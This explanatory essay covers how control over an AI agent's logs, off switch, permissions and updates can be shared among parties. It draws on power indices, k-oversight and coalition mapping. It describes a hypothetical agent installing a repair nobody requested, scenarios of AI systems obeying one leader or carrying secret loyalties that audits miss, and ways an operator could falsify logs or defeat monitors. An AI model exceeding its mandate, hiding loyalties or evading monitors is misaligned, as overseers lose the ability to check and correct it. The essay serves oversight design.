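# Shared oversight of AI systems when one party controls the logs, the off switch and the permissions

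## What shared oversight is, and what it means to hold the control channels

Under shared oversight, two or more parties have agreed rights to see what the same AI system does, to limit it and to stop it. These rights come from a contract, a charter or a law. One party usually controls the logs, the off switch and the permissions because someone has to run the servers, and this causes most of the difficulty in sharing oversight.

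Suppose three software companies, A, B and C, jointly pay for an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) that finds and repairs security faults in code they all depend on. Their contract lets any two of them change the agent's permissions or stop it. A runs the servers. B notices that the agent has installed a repair nobody requested, so B and C vote to stop the agent and email A to ask it to carry out their decision.

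A decides what happens next. Its engineer can stop the agent within a minute. A can also reply that stopping in the middle of a repair is unsafe and promise to do it on Friday, stop the agent and restart it on Thursday, or report a stop that never happened. A's engineer can also widen the agent's permissions without any vote. So although A has only one vote in three under the contract and can be outvoted by B and C, it can block their decisions and act alone where the contract requires two votes.

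A is the operator here, the party that runs the system from day to day. B and C are outside parties that have rights of oversight but don't run anything. Many real arrangements work this way.

- An AI company lets an outside evaluator test or inspect its models, through access that the company can withdraw.
- A nonprofit board holds legal authority over a company whose managers run the system and write the board's briefings.
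- A vendor supplies a model to a government customer, and either may be the operator, depending on whose servers the model runs on.
- Business partners build or buy a system together and leave one partner to host it, as A, B and C did.
- States agree on limits for systems that each runs on its own territory, so that every state is the operator at home and an outside party abroad.

### The four control channels

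A control channel is a practical way to see or change what the system does. The four to track are logging, stopping, permissions and updates. A reaches all of them through administrator access, which is an account with powers over the machine that ordinary accounts lack. The US standards institute NIST's glossary entry *privileged user* describes the holder of such access as someone the organisation trusts with security functions closed to ordinary users. Those functions include creating accounts, installing patches and changing the system's configuration, according to the NIST text reproduced in CSF Tools' *03.01.07*.

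The log records what the agent did, on whose instruction, and who changed its settings. Whoever holds it can hide things. A can switch recording off for an hour, delete a line, or wait three weeks and then give B and C an extract that looks complete. Security people treat this as an ordinary risk. In guidance reproduced in CSF Tools' *AU-9(4): Access by Subset of Privileged Users*, NIST warns that privileged users who are themselves under audit may inhibit the auditing or modify the records.

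*Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes the power to cause an action from evidence authority, the power to produce, preserve, suppress or officially designate the account of it. On the paper's analysis, evidence authority becomes a cause only when the system uses the account as an input to some later action. A false log therefore does not by itself make the agent do anything. Contracts create such inputs fairly easily. Suppose B and C could order a stop only after a logged incident, and the stop command checked the log first. A could then prevent every stop by logging no incidents.

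Stopping the agent means halting it and keeping it halted. Whoever controls the off switch can refuse to stop the agent, delay stopping it, or restart it afterwards, and A's possible replies to the Tuesday email include all three. A could also shut down the copy that B and C know about and leave another one running. A less obvious problem is that the companies may depend on the agent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) raises the case of an organisation that retains shutdown authority but has no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards. If all three companies have come to rely on the agent's repairs, B and C might be afraid to use the off switch even if they had one that worked.

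Permissions differ from technical access, though the two are easy to confuse. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) defines a permission by whether the developers have enabled the system to use its capabilities through the access it has. An AI system may be able to reach and read a social media site but lack permission to post, or it may have permission to post but no connection to the site. So when B and C vote to forbid the agent to install its own repairs, A might change the permission setting but let the agent keep its password for the live servers. A system with permission to run arbitrary code on a machine can also do so without its overseer's knowledge, and by granting that one permission, A could make a long list of restrictions from B and C mostly ineffective.

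Updates are the most far-reaching control channel. A modern AI system is built around its model weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces and that determine how the model turns an input into an output, so replacing the weights replaces the model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI system to include not just the weights and architecture but also the databases it retrieves from and certain prompts (instructions in plain text), because these strongly influence what it can do. A can therefore change the agent's behaviour a good deal by editing a paragraph of instructions, and can describe the edit as maintenance.

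An update can also replace the code that writes the log, obeys the stop command or checks permissions. B and C could have working switches for those channels and lose them all in one software release. This is why Wu and colleagues count powers of update, recovery and disablement when they ask who can bring about an action. A party called the administrator may be able to bring it about alone, even if the party called the executor cannot because someone else can still refuse.

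### Formal right and effective control

The contract gives B and C a formal right to stop the agent. They lack effective control because they need A's cooperation to stop it or prevent a restart.

Wu and colleagues spell out the distance between the two as a sequence. Someone proposes a request; someone approves it; a command goes out; the command arrives at a point where the machinery can accept or refuse it; the action occurs or it doesn't. Tuesday's vote completed the approval, and everything after approval runs on A's machines. (Their preprint has had no peer review and they work for a security vendor. The sequence is a matter of definition, though, and does not depend on anyone's product.)

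Economists have worked on a neighbouring problem for longer. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions, and they trace the difference to information. In their model a superior has the right to choose among several projects and a subordinate proposes one. At the start neither knows what the projects are worth. The superior finds out with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, and each pays for a better chance of knowing with more effort. An informed superior picks her own favourite. An uninformed superior accepts whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because on average his proposal does her some good and a blind choice of her own might do her serious harm. Her expected payoff is

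EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

where B is what her favourite project would earn her, α is the fraction of B that she can expect from his favourite, and g(E) is what it costs her to inform herself. Some made-up numbers help. With E at 0.2 and e at 0.9, her choice prevails 20% of the time and his 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9). In the remaining 8% neither of them knows enough and nothing happens. She has the full right to decide in every one of these cases.

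B and C correspond roughly to the model's superior and A to its subordinate. The fit is imperfect because A also has a vote, but several of the model's results carry over. A superior checks proposals less before accepting them when they are urgent or when it has too many other things to supervise. Sharing the benefit among several owners also tends to weaken checking. Each owner who investigates does all the work but gets only a fraction of the benefit, so B waits for C to read the logs. However, if checking gets harder quickly enough as one person does more of it, several part-time readers do better than one exhausted reader. When B and C want different things, A may be able to play them off against each other, since under a two-of-three rule A needs to persuade only one of them.

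In the model, A also has a reason to withhold information. Let β be the benefit the subordinate expects from the superior's preferred decision, as a fraction of the benefit he would get from his own. He gains from helping her learn only if β is greater than e. If A is well informed 90% of the time (e = 0.9), it gains from helping B and C understand the system only if it expects their preferred decision to bring it more than 90% of the benefit of its own.

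An uninformed superior still has some power. Aghion and Tirole note that if one of the possible projects would lose her money, she can withhold approval until the subordinate proves, with evidence she can verify herself, that his proposal isn't that one. B and C could try the same by refusing A any wider permissions until A produces records they can check. This works only if their refusal keeps the permissions as they are.

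The model stops fitting here because Aghion and Tirole assume that the holder of formal authority can always reverse the subordinate's decision, so a superior who learns the facts regains real authority at once. B and C could read every line of an accurate log, understand what the agent is doing, and vote, but they would still have to wait for an engineer at A to act. They lack both information and the means to carry out their decisions, and better reports provide only the information.

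One variant of the paper's model is closer to B and C's position. In it, the subordinate goes ahead without prior approval, and the superior can halt the project later at a cost c. She steps in only when more than c is at stake. An operator has a lot of influence over c. If B and C can get a stop only by suing, c includes the expense of a lawsuit and the months it takes, so they will sensibly tolerate a great deal before they try. All of this is theory, and Aghion and Tirole say that systematic evidence is hard to get because real authority is hard to measure. The theory is most useful for predicting where a right will go unused.

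### Oversight and direct control

People use "oversight" loosely, for anything from reading a quarterly report to holding a kill switch. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, propose a stricter usage that separates it from control. Control is operational and acts before or during the system's operation. Oversight either reviews and corrects afterwards or belongs to policy and governance. They draw partly on Cullen and Brennan's 2017 work on the boards of investment funds, which found writers using "control", "monitoring" and "oversight" interchangeably. On that account, control requires both observation and the capacity to act directly, whereas an overseer watches while others act.

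A party can easily have oversight without control, or the reverse. An evaluator who reads every log at A's office but cannot halt anything has only oversight. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes the independent evaluators of today's AI companies in much the same way, as able to look and warn but not stop. If C has a switch that cuts the power to A's servers but no access to the logs, C has only control, and will end up using the switch on a guess or on A's advice.

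Oversight meant to prevent harm requires someone to have control. In Manheim and Homewood's example of anomaly detection, software alerts a person to something odd, and that person must then be able to intervene. On Tuesday B received the alert, but A had the means to intervene. Intervention must also come in time. If the agent installs a repair in four seconds and B and C take a day to vote, they can only review the repair after it is installed, whatever right the contract gives them. Later review may be enough when the damage is easy to undo, as when a bank catches a fraud in time to reverse the payment, but it doesn't help C if the agent has published C's customer data.

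Even after-the-fact review requires the outside party to know there is something to review. Stix and colleagues acknowledge a significant information gap about how companies use AI systems that they deploy only in-house. If A ran a second copy of the agent for its own purposes, B and C might never think to ask for the copy's logs.

A working off switch can still go unused if nobody is able to decide to use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control from institutional control. Technical control means that someone can in fact monitor, constrain or stop the system. Institutional control means that identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that someone should. If C's switch works but the one employee allowed to use it is on holiday, C has only technical control. On Tuesday, B and C had the opposite problem, because two people were ready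 to decide but had no switch.

### Hashes and signatures

Many schemes for dividing these powers rely on two tools from cryptography. The first is a cryptographic hash, a short string of fixed length that a public procedure computes from a file of any size. Changing one character of the file changes the string, and with a sound procedure nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same string. If A sends B the hash of Monday's log on Monday, and the log itself in March, B can recompute the hash to check whether A altered the log in between. B can also keep only the hash of the model weights that the three companies approved, and later check a file against it.

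A digital signature ties a file to the holder of a secret key. Only that key can produce the signature, but anyone with the matching public key, which the signer gives out, can check it. Signatures work well with hashes, and the US federal catalogue of security controls, as reproduced by STIG Viewer, gives signed hashes as an example of how to protect audit records.

Neither tool can detect what A did before computing the hash. If A left the unrequested repair out of Monday's log, the hash will match and the signature will be valid even though the record is false. If A has the only signing key and B kept no earlier hash, A can rewrite the log and sign the new version. If the hash of a weights file matches, B knows that the file is the approved one, but not whether A's servers are running it.

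## Deciding which powers to share

B and C could respond to Tuesday's failure by asking to share every power, with a joint log, a joint off switch and three signatures on every update. A power that takes two companies to use is harder to misuse but slower to use. While a repair waits for a second signature, attackers can exploit the fault it would fix. The three companies therefore have to decide which powers to share before they work out how to share them.

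### The case for dividing control

The most developed argument for dividing these powers is in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research institute that works on AI strategy. The report examines how one person or a small group could use AI to take over a state, a much larger problem than overseeing a repair agent. It considers systems that beat top human experts at weapons design, hacking and political strategy, and are far more capable than the AI of April 2025. It describes three routes to a takeover.

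One danger is an AI workforce that obeys a single leader. Even dictators need soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a follow-up from 2026, gives the example of South Korea in 2024, where several commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis. AI systems in their place might have obeyed. The danger can arise without anyone planning a coup. In one of the 2025 scenarios, a head of state insists that robot soldiers follow his orders because he is commander-in-chief, and the threat of war ends the debate early. The developers train the robots to obey both him and the law without settling which comes first, so in some situations the robots will carry out an illegal order.

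Another route is a hidden loyalty, where the AI appears to serve its institution while it works for someone else. Suppose the head of an AI company has replaced most of the research staff with obedient AI systems. The head orders those systems to build a secret loyalty into the next model, that model builds it into its successor, and eventually an army buys a descendant. The army may test the model carefully and still find nothing, particularly if the company has much better AI than the testers. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) gives this worry some experimental support. Outside audits of a model's behaviour mostly missed planted loyalties, while monitoring of the training data reliably found the poisoned samples. Outside parties therefore have reason to ask for the training records as well as the finished model.

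The remaining route is exclusive access, in which a few people have far better AI than everyone else and use it for strategy, propaganda or hacking. The AI does not have to be disloyal for this to happen. Forethought expects rising costs to reduce the number of companies at the frontier. It also expects safety restrictions to reduce the number of people inside each company who may use the strongest models, with executives well placed to exempt themselves. Once AI does most of the research, companies may no longer employ the people who needed access for their work.

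All of this could happen on a smaller scale among the three companies. A could make the agent obey only A's engineers, train it to repair A's products a day before reporting the same fault to B and C, or keep a stronger version of the agent for itself.

Forethought proposes spreading decisions, access and purchases across several parties. An AI company should have a strong independent board, and its contracts with governments should let either side veto particularly dangerous deployments. Several people should have to approve an order to a large group of autonomous weapons, and more people if the order substantially changes the objective. Trusted outsiders such as auditors and legislators should get the same access to powerful AI as the company's executives, or at least see the logs of how the executives use it. Governments should buy military AI from several providers, so that no single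 provider could subvert enough of it for a coup. But if every provider designed its product with AI from the same company, that company might have subverted them all, a risk that a buyer could easily miss.

How widely to share depends on the capability. Forethought would make AI for general strategy widely available and restrict military capabilities to a few government bodies that monitor each other. Hacking ability should go first to those who secure critical systems, under monitoring by several parties, because finding a fault is the first step to either repairing or exploiting it. The agent that A, B and C share has this ability, so on Forethought's reasoning all three should see the faults it finds, but the public should not, at least until they are repaired.

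The evidence for this is mostly argument and invented scenarios. Tom Davidson, who wrote the report with two colleagues, told the podcast host Daniel Filan in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that he put the risk of such a coup in the United States at about 10%, a number he called "very made up". Forethought partly accepts the objection that a leader strong enough to stage a coup might remove the safeguards first. It replies that some safeguards belong to other people, who would resist losing them, and that many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose.

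### Peer oversight

Forethought gives reasons to divide control but no exact test of whether a given division is enough. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) offers one. It models a process as a map of decisions, each controlled by one party, that can lead to harm or safety. A party is responsible for a harmful outcome if, at some point on the way there, it had a strategy that would have prevented the harm whatever the others did. A process has *k-oversight* if every harmful outcome has at least k responsible parties. Two-oversight protects against one rogue party, because another party could always have prevented the harm alone. In general, (k + 1)-oversight protects against k colluding parties.

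In their example, six factories around three lakes take turns dumping one load of pollutant each. Each factory can reach two of the lakes, and each lake can be reached by four factories. The fish in a lake die only if it receives four loads. One company owns the first three factories and another owns the last three. Either company can save all the fish by sending its three loads to three different lakes, because the other can then add at most two loads to any of them. Both companies are therefore responsible if fish die, and the arrangement has two-oversight.

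Now suppose there are only three factories, and two loads in one lake are enough to kill the fish. The first factory dumps in lake A, the second can choose B or C, and the third can choose A or C. If the second chooses C, the third has to dump in a lake that already has a load, and the fish die. The second factory's choice is enough to make this unavoidable, so at most one party, whoever made that choice, could have prevented the harm. No division of these three factories gives two-oversight, however many parties share them.

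Mohsen and Naumov generalize this. For each point in a process, they compute an *irrecoverability index*, roughly the smallest number of separate wrong choices between that point and certain harm. The decisions can be divided to achieve k-oversight exactly when the index is at least k at every starting point, and k parties are then enough. A computer can check this, and find a suitable division if there is one, in polynomial time, so the work grows at a manageable rate as the map gets larger.

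The result applies to releasing the model weights. If a single command publishes them, one wrong choice causes the harm, and moving that command from A to B only changes which company can make the mistake. To prevent this, the companies would have to change the process, for example by adding an earlier decision at which a second company can refuse.

k-oversight is a stricter standard than it first looks. Under the companies' contract, any two of the three can widen the agent's permissions. If A and C do so and harm follows, no single company could have guaranteed to prevent it, because a refusal by any one would have left the other two free to agree. By the definition nobody is responsible, even though the rule does keep one rogue company from widening permissions alone. A rule that needs all three signatures gives three-oversight. The model also takes for granted that each party knows what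 point the process has reached and really controls the decisions assigned to it. B and C currently have neither of these advantages.

### The case for a single holder

Hamilton, in *The Federalist 70* (1788), made the classic case for giving power to one person instead of several while defending the proposed American presidency. He argued that one person decides faster and keeps secrets better than a group, and that a group gets worse at both as it grows. Several holders can also deadlock, which is most dangerous in an emergency, above all in war. The reasons he gave were that people often resist a plan because nobody consulted them about it or because they dislike whoever thought of it.

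Hamilton's objection about blame is at least as serious. When a council shares a power, each member can claim that the others overruled him, and the public can't tell whom to punish. New York's governor shared the power of appointment with a council, and after some scandalous appointments the governor blamed the council and the council blamed his nominations. Hamilton also doubted that giving a power to a few people is any safer than giving it to one, because six or a dozen people can easily conspire and together have more influence than one person whom everybody is watching.

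Security is another reason to keep powers together. Forethought concedes that gathering AI development into one project could improve protection against theft and reduce racing between developers. Each extra copy of a model is another place to attack. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three companies independently has a 5% chance of a serious break-in each year. Keeping a full copy of the weights at all three would raise the yearly chance of theft from 5% to about 14%. This is a stronger argument against sharing copies than against sharing decisions. If a thief had to break into at least two of the companies to obtain a usable copy, the chance would fall to about 0.7%.

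There is also a democratic argument for cases where a company could veto an elected government's decisions. *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (Axios, 2026) reported that US defence secretary Pete Hegseth told the head of the AI company Anthropic, during a dispute over its limits on military use, that no company would dictate the terms of the Pentagon's operational decisions. *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?* (Wiblin, 2026) sets out and then replies to a fuller version from Palmer Luckey, who founded the military contractor Anduril. Luckey argues that even a ban on targeting innocent civilians requires somebody to judge who is a civilian and what counts as targeting. A supplier that can enforce the ban gets a say in those judgements, which he thinks belong to elected leaders.

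In *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, Gantt (2026) agrees with the limits Anthropic wanted but argues that the company should not be the one to set them. Nobody elected its managers, and a new board could quietly rewrite the terms. The company almost certainly can't see how the armed forces use its model in some classified settings, and courts would be reluctant to enforce the terms against a president. Gantt also thinks private limits weaken the pressure for public ones, because when a contract quietly restricts what an agency may do, no legislator holds a hearing and voters don't learn what their government wanted.

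Wiblin answers that elections let the public choose who decides national security policy, but don't oblige firms to supply their products on whatever terms the government likes. A far-sighted defence secretary might welcome limits, because they would also bind a less scrupulous successor. He cites a poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support company restrictions on military use as to favour unrestricted use. His argument works well for a firm that declines a contract, but is weaker for a supplier that can still switch the system off once the government has come to depend on it.

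### Testing the arguments against each other

The democratic argument counts against giving a company a veto, but not against most other ways of dividing power. Gantt wants elected representatives to set the limits, and Schneier on Security's *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (2026) also calls for new law. Forethought says in its follow-up that companies are badly placed to police governments, partly because contracts often forbid them to keep any data. It proposes comprehensive logs, authorisation by several officials, and oversight by legislatures and courts. A government that divides control among its own branches still answers to voters. Hamilton disliked executive councils but wanted a large legislature, where he thought quick decisions were more often harmful than useful.

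Buying from several suppliers would make a government less dependent on any one of them, but it would also weaken each supplier's veto. Lawfare describes critical government functions that one private company can now destabilise. PBS's *Hegseth warns Anthropic to let the military use company's AI tech* quotes an analyst who thought Anthropic had little bargaining power because its competitors had accepted all lawful uses. Forethought recommends both using several suppliers and writing a supplier's veto into contracts, but a government with several suppliers can escape the veto by switching to another.

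Hamilton's point about blame is strong against majority votes, where a member who says the others overruled him may be telling the truth. It is weaker when each party can veto a decision, because nobody who approved it can claim to have been overruled. k-oversight counts only parties that could have prevented the harm, so it excludes Hamilton's overruled councillor. The companies would still need a record of who approved what, or each would accuse the others.

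Deadlock is harder to deal with. When the agent proposes a repair, B needs to be able to block it if it is bad, whatever A does, and A needs to be able to install it if it is good and attackers are already at work, whatever B does. The companies can't have both guarantees, because A and B may disagree and one of them has to lose. Whoever divides a power therefore has to choose whether to guard more strongly against acting wrongly or against failing to act.

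That choice doesn't have to be the same for every power. Davidson suggested to Filan that one company's AI could control a military robot while another company's AI could shut it down. He also thought a very well-designed central project could carry less coup risk than the present arrangement, though several regulated projects would be better still. Even Hamilton's history has a precedent for dividing powers by task. Rome's two consuls avoided many quarrels because one governed the city while the other commanded in the provinces.

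### Which powers, and for whom

What matters for each power is whether anyone can undo its misuse and how much harm comes from waiting. Nobody can recall published weights, and a week's delay in publishing them will seldom hurt anyone. Stopping is nearly the reverse. The companies can usually restart an agent that they stopped by mistake, but an agent that keeps running while they debate may do permanent damage. Their contract requires two votes to stop, so B can only watch if A and C both hesitate. (A stop can do lasting harm too, for instance halfway through a repair, so the companies need a safe way to stop before they let one company do it alone.)

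Some uses of a single power also risk more harm than others. Mohsen and Naumov suggest that worse harms may warrant a higher k, and Forethought would require more signatures for AI research projects that use more computing power. Permission to read another folder of code needs less scrutiny than permission to delete customer data.

Updates are a difficult case because a bad one can disable the log and the off switch, and a late one can leave a known vulnerability open. The companies could let A restore the last approved version on its own, since that introduces nothing new, and require a second company to approve any other update.

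This reasoning leads to the allocation below for A, B and C. A can't satisfy a two-company rule without B or C. These are formal rights, and for now A could use its administrator access to override all of them.

| Power | Who should decide | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Reading records | Each company alone, with customers' private data masked | Reading changes nothing in the agent, and B and C can't judge the other decisions without it |
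| Stopping | Any one company | Delay may let damage spread, and the others can reverse a mistaken stop |
| Restarting | Any two companies | A can't undo a stop by itself, and B can't keep the agent off if A and C both want it back |
| Widening permissions | Any two companies; all three if misuse would be permanent | Waiting usually costs little, while a wide permission can defeat many narrower restrictions |
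| Updating | Any two companies for a new version; A alone to return to the last approved one | An update can replace the other controls, but a fault may need a quick retreat |
| Releasing weights | All three companies | Nobody can recall a copy, and delay seldom does much harm |

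## Finding out who can act alone

Before B and C rely on the new allocation, they need to find out who could bring about each action with the companies' current accounts and machines.

A chart of responsibilities won't show them who can act alone. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), divides an AI system into components and gives each exactly one accountable party. In one of its examples, an attacker tricks a chatbot into exposing personal data. The model's provider is accountable for the model's weakness to such tricks, and the application's developer is accountable for the missing checks on what the chatbot could read. This helps settle who has to fix what. But a chart that correctly named A as accountable for the agent's permissions could omit a contractor who can also change them.

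Wu and colleagues offer a method for finding people who can act alone. All three researchers work for Chengdu Havenlon Security Technology, which paid for the research. Their unreviewed preprint analyses one real device, made by the company, and several invented cases.

### Mapping one action

Suppose the companies respond to Tuesday's failure with a permission service, a small program that changes the agent's permissions once two companies approve. It runs on A's servers. B and C want to know who could now give the agent permission to delete C's customer records. The procedure for finding out, slightly simplified, has five steps.

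1. Name one action by the change it makes.
2. List every route to that change, including updates, account recovery, emergency override and maintenance access.
3. Write down what each route needs, and assign each item to a trust domain.
4. Find the smallest sufficient coalitions.
5. Ask separately who controls the official account of what happened.

The action here is the agent gaining the permission, whether or not anybody approved it. Wu and colleagues count a change as having happened even if someone later reverses it, which suits this case because ten minutes may be long enough to empty a database. A job with several parts needs several maps. For example, the agent may also need a database password, and the people who issue passwords may not be the ones who change permissions.

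| Route | What happens | Who has to take part |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vote | Two companies approve, and A's servers apply the change | A and B; A and C; or all three |
| Account recovery | A resets B's password and approves in B's name | A |
| Update | A installs a version of the service that accepts one approval | A |
| Emergency override | A's engineer uses an account that skips the vote | A |
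| Maintenance access | A's engineer edits the permissions file directly | A |

In the first row, B and C need A as well, even though their two votes satisfy the rule, because A could switch the service off before it applied their vote. Wu and colleagues treat a condition as background only if nobody has a choice about it. That usually includes the electricity supply, but not the service staying on, since A can choose to switch it off.

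A trust domain is everything that one party can administer, update or replace, counted as one unit. The permission service, the login system and the update server are three programs, but they all belong to A's domain, even if they run on three machines. One machine can also contain two domains, but only if a different party controls each part's code, keys, updates and ways of being started.

The fourth step needs a little set notation. Let R(r) be the set of trust domains that route r needs. A coalition X is sufficient if

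R(r) ⊆ X for at least one route r,

which means that X includes everyone that some route needs. To find the smallest sufficient coalitions, take the set for every route and discard any that contains a smaller one. The table gives {A, B}, {A, C}, {A, B, C} and {A}. The first three all contain {A}, so only {A} remains. The companies have built a voting system, and A can still act alone.

In the paper's worked example, one party sends commands to a signing device, another runs the device and can refuse them, and a third maintains its software. Signing normally requires the first two parties. But the maintainer, who would not appear in a diagram of the normal procedure, can install maintenance software and make the device sign without any command or approval from the others. The smallest sufficient coalitions are therefore the first two parties together, or the maintainer alone.

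B and C have to repeat the exercise for each power, with separate maps for stopping and restarting, because the answers may differ. If A rents its servers from a cloud company, that company can stop the agent by switching off the machines, so it belongs on the map for stopping even though nobody gave it a vote.

### Counting decisive votes

The permission service has two faults. A has routes that skip the vote, and B and C can't carry out a vote without A. The companies could fix either fault without fixing the other.

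The Banzhaf index, a standard measure of voting power, gives a rough idea of what each repair would achieve. A party is decisive in a sufficient coalition if the coalition would no longer be sufficient if that party left. Each party's index is the number of coalitions in which it is decisive, divided by the sum of those numbers for all parties. In the table, AB means A and B acting together.

| Who can act | All sufficient coalitions | Decisive votes for A, B, C | Banzhaf index for A, B, C |
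|---|---|---|---|
| Any two of three, as on paper | AB, AC, BC, ABC | 2, 2, 2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Any two, and A can also act alone | A, AB, AC, BC, ABC | 3, 1, 1 | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 |
| A can't act alone, but nothing happens without A | AB, AC, ABC | 3, 1, 1 | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 |
| A can act alone, and nothing happens without A | A, AB, AC, ABC | 4, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |

When A can also act alone, A is decisive in A, AB and AC, and B and C are each decisive in BC. Nobody is decisive in ABC, because any two companies are enough. When nothing happens without A, both members are decisive in AB and AC, but only A is decisive in ABC. In both cases, A is decisive three times and B and C once each.

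If A has an override, it can let the agent delete C's records on Friday night even if B and C both object. If A has only a veto, it needs B or C to agree to the deletion, but it can still block every change that B and C want.

The index gives A's override and A's veto the same score because the two rules are mirror images. *Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games* (Abe, 2026) explains that every voting game has a dual, in which the coalitions that can act are exactly those that could block in the original. If A has an override, either A alone or B and C together can make a change, so blocking one takes A and one other company, which is also what it takes to make a change when A has a veto.

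*On the inverse power index problem* (2012) notes that a game and its dual always have the same Banzhaf index. If a party makes a group sufficient by joining it, then in the dual the same party makes the group of everyone left out sufficient by joining them. For example, A is decisive with an override when it joins nobody, and with a veto when it joins both B and C. Each decisive vote in one game pairs with exactly one in the other, so the totals are equal.

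Changing to the other well-known index, the Shapley–Shubik index, doesn't help. It measures how often each party tips the result when the parties join in random order, and it gives A 2/3 whether A has an override or a veto. Abe proves that equal treatment of a game and its dual is one of five properties that together uniquely identify this index.

*The Use of Coleman's Power Indices* (Leech, 2002) recommends two measures that the sociologist James Coleman proposed in 1971. Most later writers treated them as restatements of the Banzhaf index. Both start with the number of decisive votes a party has. Its power to prevent action is that number divided by the number of sufficient coalitions, and its power to initiate action is the same number divided by the number of insufficient ones. Three companies can form eight groups, counting the empty one.

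| | A's power to initiate | A's power to prevent | B's power to initiate | B's power to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any two of three | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A has an override | 1 | 3/5 | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| A has a veto | 3/5 | 1 | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| A has both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A party can act alone if its power to initiate is 1, and nobody can act without it if its power to prevent is 1. Rescaling either measure so that the three companies' scores add up to 1 gives the Banzhaf index, which doesn't distinguish an override from a veto. Leech's real example of a veto is the International Monetary Fund, whose voting rules let the United States block certain important decisions but not pass them alone.

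Whether to worry about the power to initiate or the power to prevent depends on the action. Leech mentions raising a fire alarm as a decision that any member of a group can take alone. The companies want any one of them to be able to stop the agent in the same way, which gives each a power to initiate of 1 and a power to prevent of only 1/7. For widening permissions, a power to initiate of 1 is a warning that one party can do it alone.

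All these numbers treat every combination of votes as equally likely. Leech defends this as a description of the parties' rights, since each may vote either way, and not as a prediction. The numbers therefore don't show what happens if B habitually votes with A. With three companies, the list of coalitions is short enough to read, and an index adds little. With twenty parties, an index would be a more useful summary, but somebody would still have to check whether any coalition has only one member.

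### False separations

The counts above also depend on B and C being separate. For any party meant to be able to refuse an action, Wu and colleagues ask whether someone else can change its rule, supply everything it needs to approve the action, switch it off, or bypass it. If someone can do any of these alone, the party's refusal isn't independent of them.

**Two approvers under one administrator.** One of the paper's cases is a company that releases a payment when two of three managers approve. If a single office can recover all the managers' accounts, that office can approve twice and release the payment by itself. The three companies could make the same mistake even after closing every route by which A could act alone. Suppose B and C pay the same contractor to run their staff logins. The contractor has no vote under the contract, but it can reset a password at each company, cast both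 votes and so act as the coalition of B and C.

The main finding about the Havenlon device, which produces digital signatures, is that the computer requesting a signature can also supply the two approvals it needs. In the authors' model, an ordinary signature needs five parties: the computer that sends the request, a user and an online service that each sign it, a chip that checks those two signatures, and a second chip that produces the final one. The checking chip relies on stored certificates, which are files that identify whose signatures to accept. The authors found that the requesting computer can replace these certificates with ones that match its own secret keys, then supply both signatures itself. The final signature then requires only the computer and the two chips.

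The requesting computer still can't produce a signature alone, since it needs both chips. Wu and colleagues inspected a snapshot of the device's source code, not a finished product, and they say nobody has independently reproduced the analysis. The result is unflattering to their employer, which is some reason to believe it. A would be in a similar position if it kept the list of public keys that the permission service accepts, because it could replace B's key with one of its own and approve as B.

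**The monitored party may be able to edit the monitor's settings.** Suppose B runs a program that pauses the agent whenever it tries to delete more than ten records, but the limit is stored in a file on A's servers. A can raise it to ten million. B's program still checks every request, and a diagram of the system would look the same. The paper describes two versions of this fault. In one, the party sending commands can rewrite the signing device's rule for accepting them. In the other, it can force the device never to refuse. Every request still passes through the check in both versions, so B needs to confirm more than that nobody can bypass its monitor.

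Some false separations don't show up even in the list of smallest coalitions. In another of the paper's cases, a secure signing device accepts any request with the right credentials and approvals, and the client supplies all of them. The smallest coalition is still the client and the device's owner, because the device has to do the signing, but the owner never makes a decision. B would likewise make no decision if its server automatically approved any change that A had marked as tested. Wu and colleagues propose adding a condition that only the second party controls. For example, B could run the test itself and approve the change only if it passed.

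### Routes that nobody listed

Wu and colleagues admit that their procedure can't find a route that nobody has listed. Hidden maintenance functions, test modes, emergency passwords and physical access to the machine could all provide such a route. Two domains that look separate may also share an administrator.

Missed routes can only make the map understate who can act, because another route can add a sufficient coalition but never remove one. Once B finds a working route by which A can act alone, further searching can't overturn that finding, but failing to find one shows only that A needs help on the routes B knows about. B may not know about all of them, because A built most of the routes and B and C have to ask A for the list. It helps to ask A's engineers what they would do if the permission service broke on a Sunday night and the agent urgently needed a new permission, and to add any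 method they describe to the map.

The paper recommends recording doubts instead of settling them by assumption. If B and C can't agree whether the cloud company is a separate domain, they should draw the map both ways and see whether the coalitions change. If they can't find out who controls account recovery, they should leave the result for that route unresolved. The paper also requires a stated reason for including an exceptional power. Otherwise B could add every break-in it can imagine, and the map would show every party as able to take every action.

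Even a complete map shows only what the parties can do, not how likely A is to use its override or B and C are to conspire. It also goes out of date when someone installs new software or changes a login provider. The authors did not record how long their analyses took, so the time needed to repeat one on a large system is unknown.

### Who controls the official account

The remaining step is separate because a party can control an action without controlling the evidence about it, or the reverse. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with two versions of a system for releasing software. In both, one party can release software alone, so the smallest sufficient coalition is the same. In the first version, an outside party keeps any conflicting records and another decides which record is official. In the second, the party that releases the software does both, so only there can it release something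 and then decide what the official record says about it.

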